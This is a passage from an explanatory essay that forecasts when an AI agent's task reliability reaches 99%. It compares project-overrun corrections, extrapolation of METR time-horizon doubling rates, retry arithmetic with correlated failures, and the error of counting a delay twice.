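| IT projects | 27 months | 40 months | 54 months |
| Software projects as the teams recalled them | 32 months | 44 months | Over 48 months |
| Nuclear projects | 34 months | 49 months | 59 months |

Basing the forecast on nuclear projects instead of IT projects adds seven months to the date with an even chance of being met. Asking for an 80% chance instead of an even one adds 12 to 15 months, so two forecasters who use the same records can disagree by a year just because they want different levels of certainty.

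The fixed correction adds three years to the plan, which gives 24 + 36 = 60 months, or January 2032. This is the latest date so far, although people usually propose a fixed correction to limit the delay. Adding three years to a two-year plan multiplies it by 2.5. The participant who suggested three years was talking about forecasts of advanced AI, not one product's schedule. A forecaster who adds one year instead gets 36 months.

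### Extending the trend

A trend forecast ignores the developers' plan. The agent's 50% horizon is eight hours, and users are waiting for its 99% horizon to reach eight hours. The forecaster needs to know how many doublings separate the two horizons and how long each doubling takes.

In Ord's half-life model, the 99% horizon is 1/69 of the 50% horizon, so the agent's horizon needs to double 6.1 times. METR (2026) measured a doubling time of about 131 days since 2023 and 197 days over the whole record. At the faster pace, 6.1 doublings take about 800 days, or 26 months.

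But that assumes a constant failure rate, an assumption Ord has since dropped. The half-life model is the case where *k* is 1 in the more flexible formula described earlier. Hamilton (2026) estimated *k* at between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, and METR's newer data didn't materially change the findings.

Measurements at 80% success help to choose between these values. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) reported that 50% horizons were four to six times as long as 80% horizons. The half-life model implies a ratio of about three and a *k* of 0.6 implies almost seven, so an intermediate *k* fits better.

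| *k* | 80% horizon is shorter by | Doublings to reach 99% | Wait at 131 days each | Wait at 197 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (half-life model) | 3.1 times | 6.1 | 26 months | 39 months |
| 0.7 | 5 times | 8.7 | 37 months | 56 months |
| 0.6 | 6.6 times | 10.2 | 44 months | 66 months |

The middle row at the faster pace gives 37 months, or February 2030. At 99%, all three curves are extrapolations.

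### Trying twice

The agent may not need to succeed 99% of the time on a single attempt. Suppose it succeeds on 90% of attempts, an automatic check catches every failure, and the agent retries each failed task once. Out of 1,000 tasks, it gets 900 right the first time and 90 of the other 100 right on the retry, so its success rate is 99%.

Reaching 90% takes 3.9 doublings with a *k* of 0.7. At 131 days per doubling, that would take 17 months, until June 2028, 20 months sooner than waiting for 99% on one attempt.

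The same arithmetic would make today's agent ready immediately if its attempts were independent, but they aren't. The agent fails half the time, so seven independent attempts would all fail with a probability of 0.5^7, or about 0.8%. With a perfect check, that would give more than 99% success. But in METR's tests, GPT-5 never solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon. An agent like that would never get far above 67% on those tasks, however often it tried.

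Zhao's analysis of METR's repeated runs gives a rough estimate of how much harder it is for an agent to succeed twice than once. In his model, an agent is as likely to succeed on both of two runs of a task as it is to succeed once on a longer task. For the median leading AI model in METR's newer data, the longer task is about 1.4 times as long.

If an agent succeeds on 90% of tasks, a METR-style curve puts its success rate on tasks 1.4 times as long at roughly 86%. So out of 1,000 tasks, it succeeds on both runs of about 860. Since it succeeds on 900 first runs, it succeeds only on the first run for about 40 tasks, and it should succeed only on the second for about as many. It fails both runs of the remaining 60, so a second attempt raises success only from 90% to 94%.

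When two attempts are this strongly correlated, the agent would have to succeed on about 98.3% of single attempts to reach 99% with a retry. Reaching that rate takes 33 months, so retrying saves four months instead of 20. Zhao's result depends on assumptions that can't be confirmed with METR's data, and office tasks may differ from software ones. But even a much weaker correlation would leave more than ten failures in 1,000.

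The check also has to catch nearly every wrong result. If it accepts one in ten wrong results, the agent that is right 90% of the time delivers ten wrong results for every 900 right ones. Only 98.9% of its delivered work is then correct, and more attempts can't raise that figure. A human checker would solve the problem, but then the system wouldn't be deployment-ready in the sense used here.

### Counting the delay twice

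| View | Calculation | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' plan | 24 months | 24 months | January 2029 |
| Proportional, even chance | 24 × 1.11 to 1.40 | 27 to 34 months | April to November 2029 |
| Proportional, 80% chance | 24 × 1.65 to 2.04 | 40 to 49 months | May 2030 to February 2031 |
| Fixed | 24 + 36 | 60 months | January 2032 |
| Trend, no overrun factor | 8.7 × 131 days | 37 months | February 2030 |
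| Two independent attempts | 3.9 × 131 days | 17 months | June 2028 |
| Two correlated attempts | 7.6 × 131 days | 33 months | October 2029 |

The trend gives a wait of 37 months, to February 2030. The agent can already do the task half the time, so the whole 37 months is the last stretch. A forecaster who doubles it to 74, on the grounds that the last stretch always takes longer than expected, mistakenly adds a second last stretch and moves the date to March 2033.

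Some of the work falls outside the trend. The developers have to show that the agent reaches 99%, which takes about 300 successes in a row, and then connect it to customers' systems. Suppose they plan to spend six months on this after the model is good enough. Because this estimate comes from a plan, the forecaster can reasonably multiply it by 1.4, which gives about 8 months. The total is then 37 + 8 = 45 months, or October 2030.

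A forecaster who thinks METR's trend will slow down has good reason to predict a later date, but should do so by lengthening the doubling time. Also doubling the result "to be safe" would count the same worry twice. Multiplying the developers' plan by 1.4 and then adding three years, which gives 70 months, is double counting too, unless the three years are for something that the past projects didn't include.

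### Which input matters most

The next table starts from the 37-month trend forecast and changes one input at a time.

| Change | New wait |
|---|---|
| Users need 90% | 17 months |
| Users need 99.9% | 58 months |
| Horizons double every 65 days | 19 months |
| Horizons double every 197 days | 56 months |
| Half-life model (*k* = 1) | 26 months |
| Steeper penalty for reliability (*k* = 0.6) | 44 months |
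| Real 50% horizon is 33 times shorter than believed | 59 months |

The 65-day figure applies if progress is twice as fast as METR's trend since 2023. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz relays METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has become about twice as fast. That estimate covers one company and a general index of ability, so applying it to time horizons is a guess.

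The last row matters if the forecaster took the starting point from a benchmark. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and that benchmark-based estimates of this task length are 33 times too long for OpenAI. Closing that gap takes five more doublings of task length, or 22 months.

Benchmark horizons are also very uncertain. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. If horizons double every 131 days, going from the low end to the high end takes 16 months. The developers in the invented example avoid both problems by testing the agent on the actual office task.

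Over these ranges, the required success rate moves the date most, by 41 months, and the doubling time moves it by 37. Both change the date far more than the choice between IT and nuclear projects does. Nobody can yet know the doubling time over the next three years, but the users can work out their required success rate now from the consequences of a failure. If they can accept one wrong result in ten, they can have the agent in the middle of 2028, before the developers' own deadline.
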